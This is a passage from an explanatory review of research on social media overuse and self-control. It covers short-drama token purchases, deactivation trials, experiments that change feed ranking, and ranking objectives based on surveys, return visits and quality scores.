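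The estimated monetary loss is modest. The researchers value temptation at $1.09 an hour. The loss rises from almost nothing for the first unwanted minute to that full rate for the last, so it averages about half the rate. Over 24.3 minutes, it comes to 22 cents a day. For 254 million American users, the brief estimates a total loss of $20.3 billion a year, or about $80 each.

### Why one more episode is hard to refuse

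In *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2026) studies an American app for short dramas and argues that short episodes themselves make self-control harder. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of two selves, each item has its own chance of pulling the viewer on, whereas in Bao's model the pull covers a stretch of time, such as the next few minutes, that moves forward as the viewer watches.

Suppose each minute of watching clips is worth 5 cents less to a viewer than going to bed, but temptation makes the next two minutes seem 8 cents a minute better than they are. If clips last one minute, the next two each seem 3 cents better than going to bed and later ones seem worse, so the viewer decides to watch two and stop. After the first clip, temptation applies to the second and third, so the viewer again decides to watch two more. The same thing happens after every clip, so the viewer never stops. If clips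 lasted four minutes, temptation would apply to only the first half of the next one. That clip would seem to be worth 2 × 8 − 4 × 5 = −4 cents compared with going to bed, so the viewer would go to bed.

The app's most popular drama has 80 one-minute episodes. The first nine are free, and viewers unlock the rest with tokens, which the app sells in four packages.

| Price | Episodes covered | Price per episode | Share of purchases |
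|---|---|---|---|
| $4.99 | 8 | $0.62 | 34% |
| $9.99 | 17 | $0.57 | 36% |
| $19.99 | 38 | $0.53 | 20% |
| $29.99 | 82 | $0.37 | 11% |

Anyone who plans to watch the whole drama should buy the $29.99 package, so a viewer's first purchase suggests how much they plan to watch. An earlier and more detailed draft, Bao (2025), *Just One More Clip*, applies this reasoning to 11,512 American viewers, over three-quarters of whom never paid. Judging by their first purchase, those who paid had planned to watch 28 episodes on average, but they watched 51, or 82.1 per cent more. About 39 per cent of them spent more than they needed to, and the average overspend among everyone who paid was $5.51.

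But buying a small package can be sensible for someone who isn't sure the plot will hold up and wants to try eight episodes first. To test this explanation, Bao calculated how people's spending would have changed if everyone who bought a $4.99 package in a given stretch of the drama had bought the $9.99 one instead. For purchases between episodes 10 and 20, the larger package would have cost people $1.72 more on average, because many of them soon stopped watching. Between episodes 40 and 70, it would have saved them between 20 cents and $2.62. By then viewers presumably knew whether they liked the drama, so caution is a poor explanation for buying the smaller package.

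However, only 254 of the roughly 1,550 purchases in the test fall between episodes 40 and 70. Bao considers the test conservative because some viewers sensibly stopped after buying little, which offsets the overspending of the others. Even so, the 82.1 per cent probably includes some viewers who never had a firm plan to stop.

### Simulated limits and breaks

The 2026 version uses a model in which viewers learn how much they like the drama as they watch. It estimates an average surplus of −$0.25 per viewer. This figure counts enjoyment and habit but not temptation, and subtracts what people paid. The average viewer would therefore have been slightly better off doing something else. Bao then simulated several changes to the app.

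| Simulated change | Surplus per viewer | Platform's profit per viewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.25 | $5.32 |
| No $4.99 package | $0.21 | $4.01 |
| No $4.99 or $9.99 package | $0.32 | $3.64 |
| Default time limit, with a 10-cent cost of switching it off | −$0.16 | $4.54 |
| Default time limit, with a 50-cent cost of switching it off | $0.06 | $3.87 |
| One-minute break at each purchase | −$0.20 | $5.09 |
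| Five-minute break at each purchase | −$0.07 | $4.61 |

Removing the smallest package helps more than any of the limits or breaks. It forces people to decide about 17 episodes at a time instead of eight, and the share of viewers who pay falls from 23 to 14 per cent. In every simulation, the platform loses more than the viewers gain, so it has no commercial reason to make the change.

The estimates have changed considerably between versions. In the September 2025 draft, whose model assumes that viewers know from the start how much they like the drama, the average viewer gained 21 cents. The average length of temptation was 6.6 minutes in that draft and 11.2 minutes in a newer abstract, which Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* reprints. We should therefore put little weight on whether the average gain is just above or just below zero. In both the 2025 and 2026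 versions, larger packages, default limits and breaks would all help viewers.

Bao also extends the model to TikTok and estimates that temptation costs American users $10.2 billion a month, of which a default time limit could recover $6.8 billion. The slides rightly label this a "fun exercise", since it assumes that TikTok's users have the same tastes and temptations as the viewers of one melodrama. The result is also hard to reconcile with the brief's estimate for social media as a whole, because the loss on TikTok alone would be $122 billion a year, six times the brief's figure.

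### What happens when people leave

If much of this use is unwanted, people who stop should feel better. In the phone experiment, paying people to cut down improved an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. The improvement came mostly from better concentration, and Allcott and colleagues found no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The index rose by 0.04 standard deviations with the limits, which could be chance.

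An earlier trial by some of the same economists, *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks and also found an improvement of 0.09. A much larger trial, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), has since found smaller effects. Independent academics ran it with Meta researchers before the 2020 American election and had the final say over the analysis. The researchers offered a random 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off one platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off it for the first week, so the trial measures the effect of five more weeks away. Participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious.

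| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 19,857 | 15,585 |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| A typical person moves from the 50th percentile to the | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Compared with an average psychological intervention | 22% as large | 15% as large |
| Fall in time on the platform's app | 37 minutes a day | 20 minutes a day |
| Fall in total time on phone apps | 9 minutes a day | No clear change |

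Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the improvement is equivalent to about four people in a hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Facebook result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the Instagram result did not meet the researchers' own standard of significance once they adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested.

The last two rows of the table may explain why the effects are so small. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the freed time on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. The trial therefore mainly compares Facebook or Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps, and provides little evidence about what would happen if people replaced their feeds with sleep or time with friends.

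The trial also left out the people who would probably have missed the platforms most, since it accepted only those willing to leave for $25 a week. Fewer than 1 per cent of those invited completed it. But studies that compare heavy and light users are not a good substitute. When the researchers applied those studies' usual methods to their own data, the results differed from the experiment's in unpredictable directions.

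Some groups may gain more than the averages suggest. On Instagram, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to the 54th percentile, while no other group showed a clear effect. On Facebook, people over 35 gained more than younger people. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, so the differences need confirming in another trial.

Heavy users did not clearly gain more from leaving than light users. In the phone experiment, by contrast, payments and limits improved a combined measure of addiction and well-being two to three times as much for people who had wanted to cut down or had more signs of addiction as for others. This fits Ahmed and colleagues' finding that regret depends more on overshooting one's intentions than on time spent. On this evidence, someone content with spending three hours a day on an app may gain less by stopping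 than someone who spends one hour and keeps trying to quit.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

These trials paid people to leave while most of their friends stayed, and someone who leaves alone may miss out on jokes, plans and gossip. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with real money to test whether college students would want everyone to leave TikTok or Instagram together. By the standard measure, which is the payment a person would need to leave on their own, the students benefited from both platforms. Once the researchers counted the harm that other people's use does to non-users, the benefit became a loss. Some active users would have preferred the platform not to exist and would have paid for everyone to leave.

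These answers can be consistent. Suppose a student would want $40 to quit TikTok while everyone else stays, but would pay $20 for everyone to quit (both figures are invented). If a world without TikTok counts as zero, using it along with everyone else is worth −$20 to the student, and being the only one without it is worth −$60. The student is better off staying as long as the others stay, and a conventional study would record a benefit of $40.

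Standard estimates of consumer surplus take other people's use as given, so they count the student in the example as gaining $40. This affects the largest estimates of what social media is worth. Research cited in the 2026 brief by Allcott and colleagues puts the surplus from individual platforms at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in the United States. Spread over 254 million users, that is roughly $200 to $1,200 each, compared with a loss of about $80 from overuse. If both figures were right, self-control problems would take away only part of a large gain.

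The experiments with students don't show that the true total is negative. Fear of missing out is probably stronger among college students than among, say, retired people who use YouTube to learn how to fix a tap. People who mainly want the videos may care little whether their friends have the app.

Even people with good self-control can be caught in such a trap, and a time limit would not free them. One remedy is for people to commit together. "Wait Until 8th", an American campaign that over 145,000 families have joined, asks parents not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when they are about 14. A family's pledge takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade have signed, so that no child is the only one without a phone.

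The two problems can also make each other worse. If one student's late-night scrolling leads to more posts and replies for friends to read, the friends have more reason to stay up too, and their habits grow stronger. The phone experiment's model leaves this out, which is another reason its estimate of unwanted use may be too low.

### Which part of the product is responsible?

None of these studies shows how much of the harm comes from the ranking algorithm. The software in the phone experiment recorded which app was open but not what was on the screen. A limit on Instagram also cuts off messages from friends, notifications and autoplay, and the person might have been trying to escape any of these. People set the tightest limits on Facebook, followed by browsers, ahead of YouTube and Instagram. A browser has no feed of its own, although people may have used it to visit sites that do.

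Viewers have to unlock the short drama's episodes in order, so an algorithm has nothing to rank. If Bao is right about why viewers kept buying, short episodes and a tempting plot can cause a self-control problem without a recommender. A feed that learns which clips each person can't resist might make the problem worse, but we can't estimate by how much from the drama data.

Deactivating an account removes the ranking along with everything else on the platform, and people then spend much of the freed time on other apps that rank content by engagement. If TikTok's ranking does as much harm as Facebook's, a trial in which people move from one to the other will measure little of that harm. The collective trap depends on who else uses the platform, so it could exist even with a chronological feed.

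In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues call a feature addictive if people use it in the moment but would choose in advance not to have it, and engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. Both kinds of feature raise use, but a company could tell them apart by giving a random group of users a new ranking and a tool for setting limits. If those users spent more time on the app but set tighter limits than users with the old ranking, the new ranking would probably be addictive. If they spent more time and set looser limits, it would probably be giving them something they wanted.

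## What happens to users when the ranking is changed

Trials in which people quit a platform can't separate the effects of its ranking from those of the rest of the platform. A more direct test keeps people on the same app and changes only how it chooses the posts they see. If ranking by engagement makes people worse off, a randomly chosen group that gets a different ranking should do better than a group that keeps the old one. Researchers have run such trials on TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X, mostly without the companies' help.

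### Turning off personalisation

*For you vs. for everyone* (2025), a University of Amsterdam study, followed 88 TikTok users for two weeks. Participants kept their usual feed for the first week and switched to a less personalised one for the second. They answered a daily survey and sent in screenshots of their app usage. In the second week they opened TikTok less often, spent less time on it and reported more self-regulation, but they also enjoyed it less.

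Everyone went through the two weeks in the same order, and no comparison group kept the usual feed throughout. Daily questions about TikTok might make people watch less by the second week, whatever the feed showed them.

Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, report a larger two-week experiment with 612 people in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling. SIPS's *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a psychology conference abstract, appears to describe the same trial at an earlier stage, with 700 participants and a control group that used TikTok as normal. Turning off personalisation reduced problematic use (broadly, use that people struggle to control). It had no measurable effect on mental health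 or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other side. Participants knew which feed they had, so some may have reported better control because they expected it.

The economist Juanjuan Meng's team at Peking University ran a longer trial on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, described in *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*. The researchers paid one group of users to go without personalised recommendations for four weeks and another to stop using Douyin altogether. Afterwards, the group without personalisation used Douyin less than the control group, had a lower opinion of it and rated their own efficiency at work or study higher. The group that had quit showed no significant change in later use and reported worse mental health.

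Habit alone doesn't explain this pattern. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, people who cut down kept using their phones less afterwards, so four weeks without Douyin should have reduced later use at least as much as four weeks of dull recommendations. Perhaps a dull feed lowers people's opinion of the app and abstinence doesn't.

The Douyin trial may also have changed more than the ranking. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, which appears to be its registry entry, states that participants stopped the algorithm by logging out of their accounts. Logging out probably made it harder to keep up with friends and followed accounts. In *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, Gao, Gao and colleagues planned to repeat the trial in December 2024 with the same method and weekly questions about sleep, loneliness and anxiety.

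### Less use and less enjoyment

The Amsterdam participants gave up some entertainment and gained some control over their time. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of self-control shows why we can't tell from a fall in both use and enjoyment whether they were better off.

Take the earlier user for whom the pull towards one more item (p) was 0.8. This user wanted five items per session, viewed nine and had a welfare of 1. Suppose that without personalisation the average item is worth 1.6 instead of 2, and interest fades sooner, with q falling from 0.8 to 0.7. The user now wants only 3.3 items. The table shows what happens for three possible values of the new pull. (All these numbers are invented.)

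| New pull (p) | Items viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

In every row the user watches about half as much as before and gets less from each item, but welfare rises in the top row, stays the same in the middle row and falls in the bottom row. The outcome depends on how much of the lost viewing was unwanted.

The improvements in self-regulation and problematic use suggest that at least some of it was. But people also find it easier to stop watching something boring, so a service could improve its users' self-control by showing them dull content. Researchers could learn more by asking people who have tried both feeds which one they want to keep. Gao and colleagues plan to ask participants whether they would be willing to turn personalisation off. A fair number of people who enjoyed the personalised feed more might still choose the other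 one, just as people who like biscuits might choose not to keep them in the house.

### Switching to a chronological feed

The largest trials of chronological feeds took place during the 2020 American election. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers worked with Meta to switch a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers found no significant effect on their political attitudes.

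Many people took this as evidence in the algorithm's favour. The introduction to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center podcast interview with Guess, says that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization". The trial provides less evidence about users' own welfare, because its main outcomes concerned politics.

In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For you" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Roughly three-quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had used the ranked feed before, so the researchers could compare people who switched the algorithm on with others who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who switched it off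 with others who kept it.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |
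| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 SD | +0.01 SD |

Only the first four effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant. In raw numbers, 25 per cent of the people who switched it on thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Such a shift does not establish whether the person is better or worse off. Satisfaction with life, the measure closest to welfare, did not clearly change.

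Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. The ranked feed showed them more posts from conservative activists, and some users began to follow such accounts. Even their chronological feeds then contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so their chronological feeds still reflect much of its influence. This may help explain why the Meta trial found no effect on political attitudes.

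The asymmetry could also come from differences between the people on each feed. X sets people to the ranked feed by default, so those on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older and better educated. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in ways the researchers did not measure.

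### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A chronological feed is a crude alternative because it removes the good recommendations along with the bad ones. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) instead tested five new rankings, four designed to reduce polarisation and one to improve people's knowledge of the news. They chose three through a competition among researchers and the other two themselves.

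Participants installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. When someone opened one of these sites, the extension collected the first batch of posts, usually about 50, and sent the text to the researchers' server. The server reordered, removed or added posts and returned the new feed after half a second. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so a slower page could not explain any difference between the groups. The trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people.

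The rankings worked as follows:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious, respectful or well reasoned.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and moved down insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
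- **Diverse Approval** replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15 per cent of the feed, matched to topics the person had been seeing.

The table shows the effects compared with the platforms' own rankings. A negative number means less polarisation in the second column and worse experiences in the third. The last three columns give the change in minutes per day.

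| Ranking | Polarisation | Experiences | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 SD | −0.025 SD | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 SD | −0.016 SD | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 SD | −0.064 SD | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 SD | −0.010 SD | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044 SD | −0.068 SD | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
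| All five, as reported | −0.027 SD | −0.038 SD | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

Polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations on average. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties started at around 40 points and shrank by about 1.5. Stray and colleagues compare this with a rise of 0.6 points a year in the United States over recent decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar change of 2.1 points from a ten-day trial on X that moved hostile political posts down the feed.

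Users' well-being didn't improve. The average effect was −0.003 standard deviations on a standard five-question index of how often people have felt cheerful, calm or rested. Reported experiences on the platforms got slightly worse. The researchers asked whether people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The abstract describes the result as more negative experiences, while the main text describes it as fewer positive ones. The experience index combines both, so it doesn't show which changed. The evidence for worse experiences is statistically stronger than the evidence for lower polarisation.

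Most of the decline came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting and that people may dislike posts that contradict their beliefs. They also note that these rankings added posts from accounts people didn't follow. Those added posts can't be the whole explanation, because Diverse Approval also included them without clearly making experiences worse. Add News had the largest estimated reduction in polarisation and the worst effect on experiences, so a ranking may be good for a country's politics even if users find it unpleasant.

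### Why did people spend more time on X?

If a platform's ranking already maximised use, any other ranking would reduce use. That is roughly what happened on Facebook and Reddit, but on X, four of the five alternative rankings increased the time people spent. The reported average increase was 0.32 minutes a day, about a tenth of participants' usual three minutes.

The average may be too high. The paper gives nearly identical time figures for all five rankings together and for the two bridging rankings alone, and the simple average of the five separate estimates for X is only 0.13. The headline numbers may therefore describe the bridging rankings rather than all five. Those two increased time on X, though the estimate for Uprank Bridging alone is uncertain.

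Stafford reports in *Another algorithm is possible* that Stray admits the researchers don't know why the platforms differed. Stafford guesses that X had pushed infuriating content so far that a calmer feed came as a relief. This is speculative, but Facebook and YouTube had also found that they could demote some bad content without losing engagement. X may also have been optimising for replies in a way that reduced the time people spent there. The total number of likes, shares and other actions on X also rose, which is weak evidence against this, because that total doesn't give replies the extra weight that X did.

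If calmer rankings hold people's attention for longer, some of the harm from X's feed came from optimising engagement badly. However, participants' experiences didn't improve with the extra time.

### Why the effects are so small

These trials found little or no change in how people felt in general. Short duration explains some of that, since two weeks without personalisation may be too little time to change a habit that took years to form, or to recover from lost sleep. It is a weaker explanation for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, because its last survey came at least three months after the new rankings began on most of the platforms. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users adjust to a new algorithm within about that time.

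The changes to what users saw were also small. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where it recorded about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined. Half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, so for many of them, most of what they saw was still ranked by engagement. In the Meta trials, there wasn't much bad content to remove. According to figures collected by the economist Cunningham (2023), uncivil posts made up only about 3 per cent of what the control group saw on Facebook. Meta had also sharply reduced partisan content before the trials began.

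In the Meta trials, everyone else's feed stayed the same. A participant with a calmer feed still had friends who were angry about something they had just read, and still had reason to keep up with them. Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what the trials would measure, after allowing for this and for their short duration and small dose. The trials could rule out effects above roughly 0.03 standard deviations. An effect 20 times that size would be 0.6 standard deviations, compared with a rise in American polarisation of about 1.1 over 40 years.

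This multiplication shows how large an effect the trials could have missed, but it is not evidence that the effect exists. Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation, because polarisation had been growing in the United States for 20 years before social media appeared and has not risen consistently in other countries. Claims about a hidden harm to welfare also need independent evidence. Bursztyn and colleagues' work on collective traps provides some, at least for students.

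A few thousand people with a browser extension were not enough to give creators a reason to change what they made. In Immorlica and colleagues' model, much of the harm comes from creators competing for engagement, and a trial that re-ranks their existing posts leaves that harm in place. Stray and colleagues expect creators to become more constructive if a whole platform changes its ranking. Creators might also learn to fake whatever the new ranking rewards.

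The choice of measures probably matters more than any of this. Participants in the TikTok trials reported better self-control, while trials that measured mental health or life satisfaction mostly found no effect. The phone experiment in the previous section similarly improved concentration but produced no clear gain in happiness. Nobody seems to have asked participants in the larger ranking trials whether they had stayed longer than they meant to, or whether the time was well spent. There is therefore some evidence that personalised feeds leave people worse off by their own considered preferences, but almost none that they worsen mood. The evidence on preferences comes from short trials whose participants knew what had changed.

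Finally, the true effect on mood may be small. Five extra weeks away from Facebook improved people's emotional state by only 0.06 standard deviations, and changing the ranking should usually do less than removing the whole platform. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge could reliably detect only effects on well-being of about 0.05 standard deviations or more. If better ranking delivered a third of the benefit of leaving, a simple trial would need around 39,000 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting it. Stray and colleagues contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment to get 9,386 participants. Meta could assign that many users to a new ranking in an afternoon, but it would still have to survey them about how they felt.

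## Other objectives and how they fail in turn

Unlike outside researchers with a browser extension, companies can change what their own systems optimise. Several have added survey answers, return visits or quality ratings to their ranking formulas. These are usually better evidence of what people want than clicks are, but they are still proxies.

### Ranking by predicted survey answers

The Chinese video company Kuaishou asks some viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?", and lets them answer satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the question appears on about 0.5 per cent of views and that viewers answer fewer than 2 per cent of the time, which gives less than one answer per 10,000 views. If the company trained its ranking model on all its signals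 together, clicks and watch time would outweigh the answers. It therefore trains a separate part of the model to score satisfying videos above dissatisfying ones, and uses those scores to adjust the main ranking.

Kuaishou tested this for seven days in two parts of its service. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9 per cent in one part and 0.5 per cent in the other, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7 and 1.1 per cent. Watch time rose by about 0.5 per cent in both.

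Facebook asks viewers of its short videos how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that predicts the answer, using the main system's engagement predictions among its inputs. Of the videos that Meta's older rules identified as matching a viewer's interests, 48.3 per cent did, compared with 63.2 per cent for the new model. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.8 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

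Neither question covers whether people had meant to be watching. Someone who watches celebrity gossip until 2 a.m. could truthfully say that every video was satisfying and matched their interests, and still regret staying up to watch them.

The choice of survey question also affects the result. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items. Participants had often found that people gave significantly different answers when asked whether a post angered them and whether it would anger others. Some companies had tried different wordings until the answers agreed with quality measures they already used, so the resulting surveys can't serve as an independent check on those measures.

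Meta researchers compared three questions by how much the answers helped to predict whether a person would return the next day. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, give these results:

| Survey answer added to the model | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| Does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
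| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |

The question about time comes closest to considered preference, but it added nothing, so a company that chose its surveys by how well they predicted return visits would drop it. The question that helped most has a weakness, because people who keep failing to quit an app could truthfully say they are very likely to return. When Meta used predicted answers to that question in its ranking for 14 days, visits per user rose by 0.03 per cent and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6 per cent. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that such short tests don't establish long-run value to users.

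### Errors in the predictor

One platform told the workshop that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers. If both followed bell curves, the 1 per cent of videos with the best predicted answers would have real answers only about 0.5 standard deviations better than average, compared with 2.7 if the predictions were perfect.

Some of the errors may also favour compulsive content. A predictor that relies on engagement may learn that satisfied people watch for longer, and then give high scores to videos that people find hard to stop watching, even if they aren't satisfied. Kuaishou checked its survey by confirming that satisfied viewers also engaged more. This suggests that people weren't answering at random, but a survey is most useful where the answers differ from what behaviour would suggest.

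*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) found that when recommenders built on language models were trained to optimise a learned score, the score and the accuracy of their recommendations diverged. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) traces part of the problem to a component of the score that is the same for every user. Because this component favours the same items for everyone, the recommender learns to show everyone the same things. This happened even with scoring models that gave personalised rankings when used directly. The scores in these experiments came from past behaviour, but a satisfaction predictor could have the same flaw.

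Kuaishou has also tried to improve its ranking without more surveys. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2026) looks for videos on which behavioural predictions conflict, such as one that ranks third for watch time and eightieth for likes. It gives these videos more weight in training and reports that the rankings then agree better with survey answers. A video that people watch but don't like may well be one they can't stop watching, so this is a sensible place to look. But the model still learns from the same behaviours, with no information about which is more reliable when they conflict.

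*MTRec* (2025) infers satisfaction from behaviour alone. It starts from the premise that a click doesn't show that a user was satisfied, but its live-test result is a 7 per cent rise in viewing time, which doesn't show satisfaction either.

Even a company that cared only about its users should not rank by surveys alone. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, prove that, if creators don't adapt, the best weight for a signal is proportional to

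(average difference in the signal between a better and a worse item) / (variance of the prediction error)

Suppose predicted survey answers differ by 0.4 on average between good and bad videos, with an error variance of 0.8, while predicted clicks differ by only 0.1, with an error variance of 0.1. The formula gives 0.5 for surveys and 1 for clicks, so clicks should get twice the weight even though they are a worse sign of value. More survey answers would reduce the error in the survey predictions and so increase their weight. Under the formula, a behaviour that is more common with bad items should still count against an item.

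### Return visits as a goal

Retention over weeks or months is harder to raise with a misleading thumbnail, but it is also hard to optimise directly. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* points out that return visits are sparse, come late and are only partly due to any one recommendation. It therefore looks for earlier signs, by examining which behaviour preceded a rise to at least three days a week among people who had used Pinterest on at most one day a week for two weeks.

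Other systems also use an intermediate step. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), also about Pinterest, describes ranking items higher when a person is likely to save them and come back to them. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes how Spotify combines predictions of whether someone will try a podcast or album and how strong a listening habit will follow.

A weekly podcast habit may be a good thing, but it raises retention in the same way as a habit that someone has been trying to break. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the user whose welfare falls from 5 to 0 as the app's pull grows comes back at every level of pull. Retention shows at most that people expect a visit to be worth something, and those who underestimate the pull may be wrong.

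### Inferring benefit from the timing of visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a way to separate the two kinds of return. They assume that an impulsive urge to reopen an app fades quickly, while a useful visit makes people more likely to return for longer. Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. A person's rate of visits at any moment is

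rate = μ + the sum, over all past visits, of (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is the rate at which the person would visit regardless of past visits, and s is the time since a given past visit. That visit triggers an average of α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through benefit. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, and the benefit effect fades at the slower rate β₂.

The two αs depend on which items the user saw. The model represents each item by a list of numbers and each user by two such lists, one for what tempts them and one for what benefits them. The better the items in a session match one of the user's lists, the higher the corresponding α.

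In most of the researchers' simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1. Suppose that time is in days, that a session of gossip has an α₁ of 0.4 and an α₂ of 0.1, and that a language lesson has an α₁ of 0.1 and an α₂ of 0.4. Each session then triggers half a visit on average, so the two can be told apart by the timing of the visits but not by their number.

| Time since the session | Added visits per day after gossip | Added visits per day after the lesson |
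|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 12 hours | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The method searches for the values that make a person's recorded visits most likely, then ranks items by estimated benefit alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no two sets of values produce the same pattern of visits, and that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow. The proofs require that the two effects fade at different rates, that the person sees sufficiently varied content, and that what the person sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. A real recommender would have trouble meeting the last condition because it learns from people's earlier visits.

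The researchers tested the method only on synthetic data generated from the same model. Ranking by estimated benefit achieved the highest possible score. Ranking by temptation and benefit together, their stand-in for engagement, scored about half as much even when the two were only slightly opposed. When the effects of temptation and benefit faded at the same rate, the method could not distinguish what tempted the user from what benefited them.

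The amount of data needed is another obstacle. To test different rates of fading, the researchers used 1,024 sequences of 1,000 visits each, all by one simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to make that many visits. Fewer visits might be enough for a rough estimate, and the researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike.

The assumption that impulse fades quickly is the most doubtful part. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, habits formed in one three-week period still affected use in the next, and this method would count such a lasting habit as a benefit. It could also undervalue a video that teaches someone to mend a tap, because the viewer has no reason to come back once the tap is fixed.

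A company could also use the estimates to maximise the number of people who visit each day. The researchers warn that it might then do best by showing tempting items often enough to keep renewing the short-lived urge.

### Quality scores

A quality score gives an item the same rating for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, a machine-learning model or a simple rule, such as one that marks down copied posts. Facebook also looked at who responded to comments, and found in 2020 that comments that engaged people of differing politics tended to be much better than comments that engaged only one side. A score based on responses from both sides should be harder to fake than a count of likes, because a creator's existing fans can't raise it by themselves.

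People do manipulate some of these signals. Cunningham and colleagues report that users strategically block or report posts to push them down in other people's feeds. Platforms respond by capping the effect of such feedback or by giving each user a trust score.

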